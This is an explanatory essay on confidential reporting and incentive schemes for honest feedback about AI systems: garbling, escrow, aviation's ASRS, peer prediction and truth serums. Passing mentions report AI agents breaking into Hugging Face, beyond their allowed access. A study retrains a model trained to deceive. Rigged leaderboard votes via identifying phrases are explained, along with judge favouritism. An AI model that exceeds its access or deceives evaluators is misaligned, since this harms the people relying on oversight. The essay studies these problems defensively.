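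Not asking for the worker's team and supervisor had no clear effect on the reporting of threats or sexual harassment, and at most a weak effect on the reporting of physical harassment. The friendly chat had no clear effect either. Removing identifying details from an AI feedback form might have just as little effect. But the interviewers got the workers' phone numbers from the company's personnel department, so workers may have felt identifiable whether or not anyone asked for their team.

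Some workers may not have understood the method, since about 9% of those in the garbling group got at least one of the two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of these workers' answers as "no", garbling still increased reports by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points for each type of harassment.

Workers might also have responded to the reassuring tone of the explanation, which said it was "safe to report an issue". To check this, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the explanation had made workers more trusting, those in the garbling group should have complained more about this too, but they did not. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the matter open and suggest an experiment with the same wording in which the computer changes only one answer in 100.

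The stakes in the experiment were also low, because the company received only overall results. Workers might be more afraid, or more tempted to lie, if a recorded complaint led to action against a supervisor. According to Boudreau and colleagues, the theory implies that an organisation should first respond mildly and add noise until people are willing to complain, then keep the noise constant while it strengthens the response. Their experiment covers only the first step.

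### When respondents add the noise themselves

Randomised response, an older method that Warner proposed in 1965, has the respondent add the noise herself. In one version, she rolls a die where the interviewer can't see it. She says "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. The interviewer can't tell whether a "yes" was her honest answer or was required by the die.

This works only if people obey the die, and many don't want to give a damaging answer that isn't true. Suppose 20% of 1,000 raters have seen a fault. About 333 raters roll a 1 or 2 and are supposed to say "yes", and about 133 of the other 667 honestly say "yes". If everyone obeys, there are 467 "yes" answers, and the estimate is (0.467 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 20%. If half of the 333 refuse to say "yes", there are only 300 "yes" answers, and the estimate is an impossible −5%.

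Disobedience also removes the protection, because when fewer people say "yes" on the die's instruction, a "yes" is stronger evidence of a real complaint. That gives others more reason to disobey. Boudreau and colleagues cite research by Chuang and others that found widespread disobedience, and a laboratory study by Chassang and Zehnder in which randomised response broke down over time but garbling by computer did not. A company that surveys the same raters every month would therefore have more trouble with the die than a researcher who surveys them once.

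One advantage of the die is that the respondent need not trust the organisation running the survey. With garbling, she can't see whether the computer really changes any answers. Boudreau and colleagues think randomised response may be better for large one-off surveys by organisations people have little reason to trust. For AI users, a developer could combine the benefits of both methods by putting the garbling in open-source software on the user's device. The software would always follow the procedure, outsiders could check the code, and the developer would receive only the garbled answer.

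### What garbling costs

Garbling gives poor estimates for small groups. If 20% of people have seen a fault, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, but about 14 points with ten. In the Anthropic survey described earlier, five of 16 staff first chose a worrying answer. Garbling at the same rate would have added an error of about 10 points, or one or two people. Anthropic could have learned that several employees were worried, but could not have reliably told whether there were three or seven.

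Boudreau and colleagues reduced the noise by fixing the number of changed records in advance. With exactly two changes among ten people, the standard deviation falls from about 14 points to 7. However, this protects reporters less if the records leak. A manager who knows that the computer marked two records and sees three complaints can be certain that at least one is genuine. If the computer had decided separately for each person, it could have marked all three.

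Interviewers also can't follow up a garbled complaint by asking what happened, because the people whose answers the computer changed would have nothing to describe. In Bangladesh, interviewers asked workers who complained under direct questioning whether they had also told the company, but had to leave this question out of the garbled interviews.

Garbling is a poor way to collect flaw reports, because a developer that learns that 20% of raters have seen a dangerous answer still doesn't know what the answer was. Garbling could be more useful for asking raters or testers about their own treatment, for example whether anyone has pressed them to soften a finding. If many say yes, the developer's board or a regulator could order an investigation without knowing who had been pressed.

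Garbling doesn't prevent fake reports either. The formula removes only the noise that the computer added. If a rival company added 100 fake raters to the survey of 1,000 and they all answered "fault", the estimate would rise from 20% to 27%. Nobody could question the fake raters about their answers, because garbling hides what each rater originally answered.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of false accusations by workers who might want a supervisor's job. Factories usually promoted only people with at least eight years of schooling, so such accusations should have made the effect of garbling larger among them, but it was not consistently larger. The stigma attached to harassment also gave workers a reason not to invent it. A rival developer inventing complaints about an AI system would face no such stigma. The organiser of an AI survey could limit fakes by allowing one answer per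 verified tester, but would then have to know who the testers were.

The response should also allow for the chance that a complaint is false. Boudreau and colleagues consider a noisy complaint a reasonable basis for sending a supervisor on a training course, but not for dismissing him. The equivalent for an AI model would be to test it again before restricting its use. Retesting would do little harm to an innocent developer, so rivals would gain little by lying.

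### Holding complaints until others match them

Another design is escrow, which Boudreau and colleagues associate with a 2012 article by Ayres and Unkovic. A third party keeps a complaint secret and releases it only when someone else makes a matching one. For example, testers who think a developer dropped them because of a harsh report could each deposit an account of what happened. Nobody would have to come forward first, and each complaint would carry more weight because others supported it.

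Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrow would have helped most of the garment workers. On teams where at least one worker reported harassment by the supervisor, the estimated chance that a second worker also reported it was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. An escrow would therefore have kept most of these complaints secret. However, the estimates are based on an average of seven workers per team, and the average team had 53 members. If the whole team could have used the escrow, there would probably have been more matches.

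Faults in an AI model should produce more matching reports than harassment does, because a model can give the same bad answer to many people. Suppose 1,000 users encounter a fault and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it. A user who reports it then has an 86% chance of a match with at least one other report. But if only three outside testers can find the fault and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, a tester who reports it has a 19% chance of a match. Escrow would therefore work best for ordinary users, even though they have the least to fear.

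Waiting for a match could also be dangerous. If a tester discovers that a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, the developer needs to know at once. The third party would also have to decide whether two differently worded reports concern the same fault. It would hold the names of everyone still waiting for a match, which a court might order it to hand over. OpenAI's subpoena to the Midas Project created a similar risk for that group's sources.

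Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, found a further problem with combining accusations. In their model, a court uses several people's accusations together to judge whether the accused committed at least one offence, and the punishment is severe. An offender then has reason to avoid harming two people who might both report him, so someone he has harmed can infer that the other potential witness probably has nothing to report. They show that witness reports can then become almost worthless as evidence, and that offences become frequent.

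This is a preliminary theoretical result about people who choose their victims. A developer might similarly choose which tester to pressure, but it doesn't choose which users encounter a fault in its model. The problem therefore applies more to complaints about a developer's conduct than to flaw reports.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people without adding noise or waiting for matches. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in 1975. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, it arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports.

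The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA removes identifying details from reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, they can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and delete any other details in the report that could identify the people involved. Only then does NASA pass urgent safety information to the FAA. The FAA promises not to ask for the identities, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

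The returned strip is also useful to the reporter. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record it, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
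- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace therefore has a personal reason to report it. The waiver raises *v*, the personal gain from reporting, and confidentiality lowers *p*, the chance of punishment. Neither protection applies to reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

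People use the system heavily. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and AIN (2025) puts the 2025 average at about 11,000. Confidentiality may not be the main reason for the growth, because the waiver also encourages people to report, and an increase in air traffic may have contributed. The number of reports doesn't establish their accuracy, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them.

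A large number of reports also doesn't show how many incidents go unreported. In a survey of 149 aerial firefighting pilots in Australia, 91 said they had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, but only 52 said they had reported it, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026). The survey doesn't test NASA's system, since these pilots work under another country's rules, but it does show that many incidents can go unreported even in aviation, which other industries often treat as a model.

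Governments may also have to protect the reports from their own disclosure laws. In October 2026, the FAA exempted from freedom-of-information requests most safety information that outside organisations share voluntarily through one of its industry partnerships (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The FAA was concerned that organisations would not share sensitive information if the public could later obtain it. The exemption does not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

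#### What AI testers could use

A reporting system for AI would need a recipient that neither builds models nor punishes people, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit. Its staff could ask a tester for the exact prompt before deleting her name, which garbling doesn't allow. Developers could accept a stamped receipt for the report as grounds for restoring a suspended account. A researcher who broke the terms of service during a test but reported the result within ten days would then have evidence of good faith. This would provide part of the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

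The waiver would help people who fear punishment for their own mistakes, such as an engineer who gave an AI agent access to the wrong database. It would help less with a tester's fear of losing her next contract. An AI regulator could waive its own penalties, as the FAA can, but it couldn't promise that a developer will hire a critical testing firm again.

Deleting names also protects reporters better in aviation, because thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake. If only four firms have tested an unreleased model, the developer may recognise a report's author even after the report is edited the way NASA edits its reports. The system would probably protect users and raters of widely available models much better than it would protect specialists who see models before release.

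### Confidential reporting of AI incidents

The anonymous channels described earlier, for flaw reports and for whistleblowers, don't give the sender a waiver like the one pilots get. Proposals for stronger protection often refer to aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends trial schemes with safe harbors for people or companies that report AI incidents early and candidly. The brief responds to incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. California officials said that incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

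*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It classes reports as open, confidential (only the recipient knows who made them) or anonymous. It also finds that a single system rarely works both for learning from mistakes and for holding companies responsible, because people who expect fines don't volunteer information. Governments might therefore need a confidential system for engineers' mistakes and a separate one for complaints that could lead to an audit. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation staff.

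A legal duty to report doesn't have to expose the people involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which requires certain aviation incidents to be reported but also requires that identities be removed and that reporters not be punished. It suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires AI providers to report serious incidents. Without such protection, an employee who told the provider about an incident might suffer for it, even though the provider had to report the incident.

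False reports would remain a risk. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use incident-reporting systems to distract regulators from real incidents. AI text generators make it easy to write thousands of plausible complaints, and a system that deletes names can't easily block repeat offenders. The recipient could reproduce each reported fault before passing the report on, but this takes time and doesn't work for complaints about a developer's conduct.

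*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also suggests that confidentiality would make companies more willing to report incidents, because they worry about getting a reputation for building unsafe agents. More reports could help developers learn from one another's mistakes. But if the published reports hid developers' names as well as reporters', customers couldn't use the reports to choose a safer model.

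## Can honest reports be rewarded when nobody can check them?

Confidentiality makes it safer to complain, but neither it nor a flat payment such as Airbnb's coupon gives anyone a reason to test a model carefully or tell the truth about it. It's easy to pay people for accuracy when their reports can be checked later, as weather forecasts can, but nobody can check whether a user really found a chatbot helpful.

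Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying each rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's report. Their method, called peer prediction, develops the suggestion in the 2000 eBay paper, which Resnick and Zeckhauser co-wrote.

### How peer prediction works

Paying raters for agreeing with each other can punish honest critics. Suppose 80% of a respected developer's models are good, and a good model satisfies a user with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4. A user who is dissatisfied with a new model still thinks it is good with probability 0.57, and expects the next user to be satisfied with probability 0.63. If she is paid only for matching the next report, she can expect to earn more by saying that she is satisfied.

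In peer prediction, a rater only has to say whether she is satisfied. The organiser uses her report to calculate the chance that a second rater will report satisfaction, then pays the first rater according to how accurate that prediction is.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be good or bad, so 60% of users are satisfied overall. Two thirds of the satisfied users have a good model (0.4 out of 0.6), so a satisfied user expects a peer to be satisfied with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or 2/3. Only a quarter of dissatisfied users have a good model, so a dissatisfied user expects a peer to be satisfied with probability 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4, or 1/2.

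The organiser gives each report a score of 1 − (outcome − prediction)², where the outcome is 1 if the peer reports satisfaction and 0 if not.

| User's report | Prediction that the peer is satisfied | Score if the peer reports satisfaction | Score if the peer reports dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 2/3 | 0.889 | 0.556 |
| Dissatisfied | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

If the peer is honest, a satisfied user expects 2/3 × 0.889 + 1/3 × 0.556 = 0.778 from reporting honestly and 0.750 from claiming to be dissatisfied. A dissatisfied user expects 0.750 from reporting honestly and 0.722 from lying. Both users therefore expect 0.028 more from honesty.

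This works because the formula is a proper scoring rule, which gives a prediction the highest average score when it matches what the person believes. Under this rule, a wrong prediction lowers the average score by the square of its error. A lie makes the organiser predict 1/2 instead of 2/3, or the reverse, so the error is 1/6 and the average loss is 1/36, or about 0.028. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as the others are honest.

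The organiser can also make careful testing worthwhile by raising the payment per point. A user who will try the model and report honestly can expect to score 0.767 points, while someone who says "satisfied" without trying it can expect 0.756. The difference is 1/90 of a point, so if a proper trial takes a dollar's worth of time, the organiser must pay more than $90 a point. Subtracting a fixed $50 from every payment doesn't change the incentives, and at about $90 a point it brings the average payment for honest users down to about $19.

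Miller and colleagues also show how to run the system at no cost to the organiser, by charging each rater for someone else's score. But raters then earn nothing on average and some end up owing money, so ordinary chatbot users would be unlikely to join.

### When everyone reports satisfaction

Suppose every rater reports satisfaction whatever she thinks. Each earns 0.889, more than the 0.778 that a satisfied honest rater expects. No rater gains by reporting dissatisfaction instead, since that would earn only 0.750. The developer would receive perfect ratings for a bad model and pay more for them than for honest reports.

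To guard against collusion among raters, Miller and colleagues suggested choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns and asking an outside expert to check. Random matching makes private deals harder, but it doesn't help if all the raters follow the same simple rule. With a balanced budget, they couldn't all profit from colluding, because each would receive 0.889 and pay 0.889. But honest raters would also only break even on average, despite spending time testing the model.

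### What it costs to outbid fear

Suppose a dissatisfied user expects reprisals to cost her $5, perhaps because she sees a 1% chance of losing an account worth $500 to her. An honest report earns her only 0.028 points more than a false one, so the organiser must pay more than $180 a point to make an honest complaint worthwhile. Miller and colleagues propose scaling payments in this way for any conflict of interest.

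At $180 a point, the organiser can subtract $100 from every payment without making any negative. A report of satisfaction then earns $60 or nothing, and a report of dissatisfaction earns $35. The average payment is $38, so 1,000 reports would cost $38,000. The testing firm in the earlier example stood to lose an expected $40,000 by writing a harsh report. Offsetting that loss would take $1.44 million a point, or about $304,000 per report after the same kind of subtraction. Reducing the risk of reprisal would usually be cheaper than paying people enough to accept it.

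The payments can also reveal who complained. In this example, anyone who sees that a rater received $35 knows that she reported dissatisfaction. A third party could hide this from the developer by combining payments for many reports into one sum, but it would still need to know what each rater said.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

To calculate the predictions, the organiser has to know how common good and bad models are and how often each satisfies people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these rates from past ratings, but a developer may have no relevant ratings for a new kind of model.

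In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method that gets this information from the raters themselves. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric mean of the predicted shares. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.)

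Suppose 100 people try a bad model and 60 are dissatisfied. As before, satisfied users predict that a third of people will be dissatisfied, and dissatisfied users predict that half will be. The geometric mean of these 100 predictions is about 42%, so dissatisfaction is more common than predicted and scores 0.34, while satisfaction scores −0.34. If the model is good and 80 people are satisfied, satisfaction scores 0.24 and dissatisfaction −0.59.

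A dissatisfied user doesn't know which kind of model she has, but she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that it is bad. She expects 0.11 from an honest answer and −0.19 from a lie. This incentive to be honest relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Weaver and Prelec cite many experiments in which people do this. In one, students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many other students would do the same than unwilling students did.

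The full method also scores the predictions, and everyone's scores add up to zero. If everyone reports satisfaction and predicts that everyone else will too, each person therefore scores zero. The group's total is the same whether its members lie or tell the truth, so the truth serum weakens the temptation to collude but doesn't reward the group more for honesty.

It also assumes that people with the same opinion make the same predictions and that no single answer noticeably changes the totals. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real predictions vary considerably among people who agree.

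### Comparing agreement across several tasks

If raters judge several models, the organiser can score them so that they gain nothing by all giving the same answer every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed for yes-or-no questions. A rater gains a point if she agrees with a peer about a model they both judged. She loses a point if her answer about a second model matches the peer's answer about a third. Raters don't know in advance which models will be used to award the point for agreement.

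In the running example, two honest raters agree about the same model 60% of the time. Their answers about two unrelated models match 52% of the time because satisfaction is common. Each rater therefore earns an average of 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 points. If both always report satisfaction, they gain one point and lose one point every time, so they earn nothing.

This simple rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. For example, if one person gives a model four stars, a peer may be more likely to give it five. Shnayder and colleagues therefore reward any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict. They show that honesty then pays at least as much as any other strategy, and that answering without looking at the task pays strictly less, a property they call "informed truthfulness". *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number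 of Tasks* (2019) notes that flat payments lack this property.

The method works with as few as two raters and three tasks if the organiser knows which answers tend to occur together, and otherwise needs many more tasks. It doesn't remove the fear of reprisal. Shnayder and colleagues assume that raters care about reports only because of the payment, an assumption that doesn't hold for a rater who fears the developer or wants to help a friend's restaurant.

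They also assume that raters value every extra point equally, which may not hold if a contractor dismisses low-scoring raters. Suppose the contractor in the first example dismisses anyone who scores below 0.7. A satisfied rater who tells the truth has a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.556 and losing her job. If she claims to be dissatisfied, she is certain to score 0.750 and keep it.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Whatever the cut-off score, honesty must give at least as good a chance of passing it as any other strategy. They found that no existing method met this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

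### What people did in experiments

Honesty is an equilibrium in these systems, but people may settle on a different one. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with a Halloween game on the website Mechanical Turk. In the game, a group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives a sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to what the other children say.

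In the main experiment, 1,988 people played, most of them in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier reports. Each person earned $1 plus their average payment per round.

| Version | Expected payment if everyone is honest | Payment if everyone names the same sweet | Groups in which everyone ended up honest |
|---|---|---|---|
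| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 5% or fewer |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | None |

In the first version, everyone in about 46% of groups ended up claiming M&M's, the most profitable answer. In the second, both sweets paid the same, but 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The third and fourth versions made it unprofitable for everyone to name the same sweet. Players largely stopped doing so, but they didn't become honest. In the fourth, they earned an average of 57 cents per round, more than the 50 cents they could have expected from answering honestly.

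Gao and colleagues also paid some people a flat 90 cents per round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. This suggests that peer prediction can make reports worse by encouraging people to look for a profitable lie. However, people with flat pay played alone and didn't see anyone else's reports, so the payment was not the only difference. The researchers also told everyone that false claims were acceptable, and honesty took no effort because players only had to name the sweet in front of them. An evaluator who has to read a long answer and check its sources is more likely to need a reward for doing so.

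Weaver and Prelec obtained better results with the truth serum. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without telling them that 24 were invented. The highest-scoring third of the truth serum group won $25 each, as did a random third of the control group. The truth serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones. This was true even when the experimenters also paid people 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The truth serum group also spent almost a minute longer on the survey.

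But the experimenters had told the truth serum group that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and pointed out that most tests of the truth serum gave people similar assurances without explaining the formula. These tests may show that people become more honest when an expert tells them honesty is rewarded, whether or not it is. Lehmann calls giving such unexplained assurances the "intimidation method" and warns that people may stop trusting them if researchers overuse them.

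In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no explanation but saw their scores as they went along, and they gradually claimed fewer invented items. Lehmann considers this weak evidence for the truth serum itself, and concludes that the evidence for such methods is too sparse to recommend them for science, policy or business.

In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, people had to guess which of two boxes was the right one. They could learn more by doing an extra task to draw a marble from the right box. The researchers fully explained how each payment worked. People whose pay depended on other participants' choices did the extra task more often than people with flat pay, though less often than people paid for guessing correctly. Peer-based payments may therefore help when honest reports require work, as they usually do in AI testing.

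Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran another practical test on their online polling platform. They report in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes that the organiser can eventually check.

### Using language models to score reports

The early methods could handle ratings and multiple-choice answers, but not written complaints, because two users might describe the same fault in different words. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how well one written review predicts another.

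Suppose one reviewer complains that a chatbot invents court cases. This review might raise the language model's predicted probability that a second review will mention invented cases from 5% to 20%. If the second review does mention them, the first earns a high score because it quadrupled that probability. A review that says only "interesting but needs improvement" would barely change the prediction.

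Two reviews can also be alike for trivial reasons, such as a similar style or a shared summary of the product. Lu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard style. In a second version, a review earned credit only for what it added to a short synopsis. They tested both versions on reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. Human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. The second version penalised AI-written reviews more heavily.

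The study scored reviews that people had already written, so it doesn't show how reviewers would behave if their pay depended on the score. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so anyone using this method to detect lazy reviewers would have to repeat the test with reviews written by the latest models.

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which raters choose the better of two answers. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes a payment scheme for these comparisons that requires each rater to judge only one pair. It relies on preferences being reasonably consistent across people. If raters tend to prefer A to B, A should do better than B against a third answer, C.

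Suppose a rater says that A is better than B. She gains a point if a second rater prefers C to B, and loses a point if a third prefers C to A. If C beats B 60% of the time but beats A only 40% of the time, she earns 0.2 points on average. If she had said B was better, she would have lost 0.2 on average. Chen and colleagues report that two real datasets supported the theory. The assumption could still fail when raters want different things, for example if some prefer short answers and others detailed ones.

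*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to AI models instead of people. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer. The other model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of this probability. If every model always gave the same answer, the expert would already expect it and no model would earn anything, so this method also removes the reward for everyone reporting satisfaction.

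Qiu and colleagues used this score to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had been trained to deceive. The retraining restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

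A weak evaluator could therefore help expose a strong model's lies by comparing the model's answers with those of others. But the theoretical guarantee covers honesty, not accuracy, so a model that sincerely repeats a common mistake still counts as honest. The guarantee also holds only if the models have the same expectations about one another's answers, or if the pool of models and experts is large and representative.

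### When users ask different questions

In the running example, a satisfied user learns something about the next user's likely opinion because both are judging the same model. But one may want a poem and the other help with a tax return, and a user who gets a bad poem learns little about how the model handles tax. Even if both users type the same words, the model may answer them differently.

Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the peer used the model for a similar task, and that a peer with a different task is satisfied with probability 0.6 regardless of the first user's experience. A satisfied user now expects a peer to be satisfied with probability 0.613, and a dissatisfied user expects 0.580. The gap has shrunk from 1/6 to 1/30. Because lying lowers the expected score by the square of the gap, the reward for honesty falls to 1/900 of a point. To offset a $5 reprisal, the organiser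 would have to pay $4,500 a point instead of $180.

Miller and colleagues suggest modelling differences in taste and asking separate questions about different qualities, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service. An AI developer could compare reports only with others about the same kind of task, and ask separately about accuracy, tone and speed. But the developer would need to know more about each user, and complaints would be easier to trace in small groups.

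Differences in expertise are harder to handle. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in a friendly, confident answer. A doctor sees the error, but other users are as satisfied as usual. If the doctor's opinion doesn't help predict theirs, she earns no more for reporting the danger than for hiding it. Her report should be scored by comparing it with those of other doctors who read the same answer.

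Peer prediction therefore suits paid raters better than ordinary users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. A developer can show several qualified raters the same conversation, but can't expect several users to have the same one by chance.

Even then, raters may agree for the wrong reason. If checking facts takes ten minutes and everyone knows that most raters like long answers, raters can all judge by length and still predict each other well. Shnayder and colleagues cite research that recommends checking a random sample of reports against the truth instead. For example, experts could check 5% of the answers, and the developer could pay raters for their accuracy on those. Because raters wouldn't know which answers the experts had checked, they would have reason to judge every answer carefully. Experts can check for invented facts and faulty code this way, but not whether a user enjoyed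 a poem.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Peer prediction is designed mainly for people who care about the payment and have little else to gain from lying. But on a public leaderboard such as Arena, a developer, an investor or a fan may want a particular model to win. Blind voting doesn't fully prevent them from favouring that model, because a determined voter might recognise it from its style, and a dishonest developer could train its model to use a phrase that identifies it.

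Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 contests against equally strong opponents. About 190 false wins would raise its share to 53% and its Arena score by roughly 20 points. If the site has 100 models and picks each equally often, the model appears in 2% of contests, so the riggers would need to see about 9,500 contests to find it 190 times. A program controlling many accounts could do this much more easily than one fan could.

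Paying voters through peer prediction probably wouldn't stop this. In the running example, at $180 a point, a voter loses about $5 in payments by voting falsely, so 190 false votes would cost about $950. A developer that expected a higher ranking to attract customers could easily afford that. Riggers might even make a profit if the organiser often scored them against one another.

Arena could look for voters whose choices are implausible. If a model wins half its contests, an honest voter has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of choosing it 40 times in a row. But someone who controls 190 accounts can cast one false vote from each, and no single account will look suspicious. Requiring proof of identity would make this harder, but voters would lose their anonymity.

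### Raters who want to change the model

A paid rater who cares how the model behaves after training may distort her feedback. She might mark down good answers that support a policy she dislikes, or exaggerate a small fault so that the developer fixes it. Lehmann notes that people who care about the final decision behave very differently from people who care only about their pay, and that the two groups require different methods.

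The calculation for a rater who wants to change the model is the same as for one who fears reprisal. If each false report is worth $5 to her, the organiser needs to pay more than $180 a point to keep her honest. One rater among thousands usually has too little influence for this to matter. False reports are a greater risk when only a few experts rate a subject, or when many raters want the same change.

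How the developer combines the ratings can also affect whether raters answer honestly. Suppose ten raters say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine of them say 5, and the tenth honestly prefers 6. If the developer takes the average, that rater can raise it from 5.1 to 5.5 by answering 10 instead of 6. If the developer takes the median, it stays at 5 with either answer, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

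But the median would also ignore her if she were the only rater who had noticed a serious danger. And training on comparisons changes many kinds of behaviour at once, so a developer can't just take the median of one number. The developer could at least look for raters who disagree with their colleagues only on certain topics, and ask them why before discarding their ratings, because some may be biased but others may know more than their colleagues.

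### AI judges and related models

AI judges can be biased even though they have no contract to lose. A judge may favour answers from a model that shares its training data or writing style, even without any intent to cheat. A developer that uses its own model as the judge may measure how much its new model resembles the old one.

One way to check for favouritism is to compare several judges. Suppose a developer's own judge prefers its model's answers 60% of the time, while judges unrelated to either model prefer them 50% of the time. The 10-point gap suggests favouritism, although the developer's judge could also be better at recognising good answers. Human experts could settle this by grading a sample of the disputed answers without knowing which model wrote them.

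Peer prediction doesn't remove the problem, because related models are good at predicting each other's mistakes. Suppose one developer enters six versions of a model that all give the same wrong answer, and three unrelated models give the right one. The wrong answers could score higher, because each one helps to predict five others, while each right answer helps to predict only two. The organiser could avoid this by comparing each model only with models from other developers and giving every developer equal weight. But if most developers train on the same web pages, their models may still share errors.
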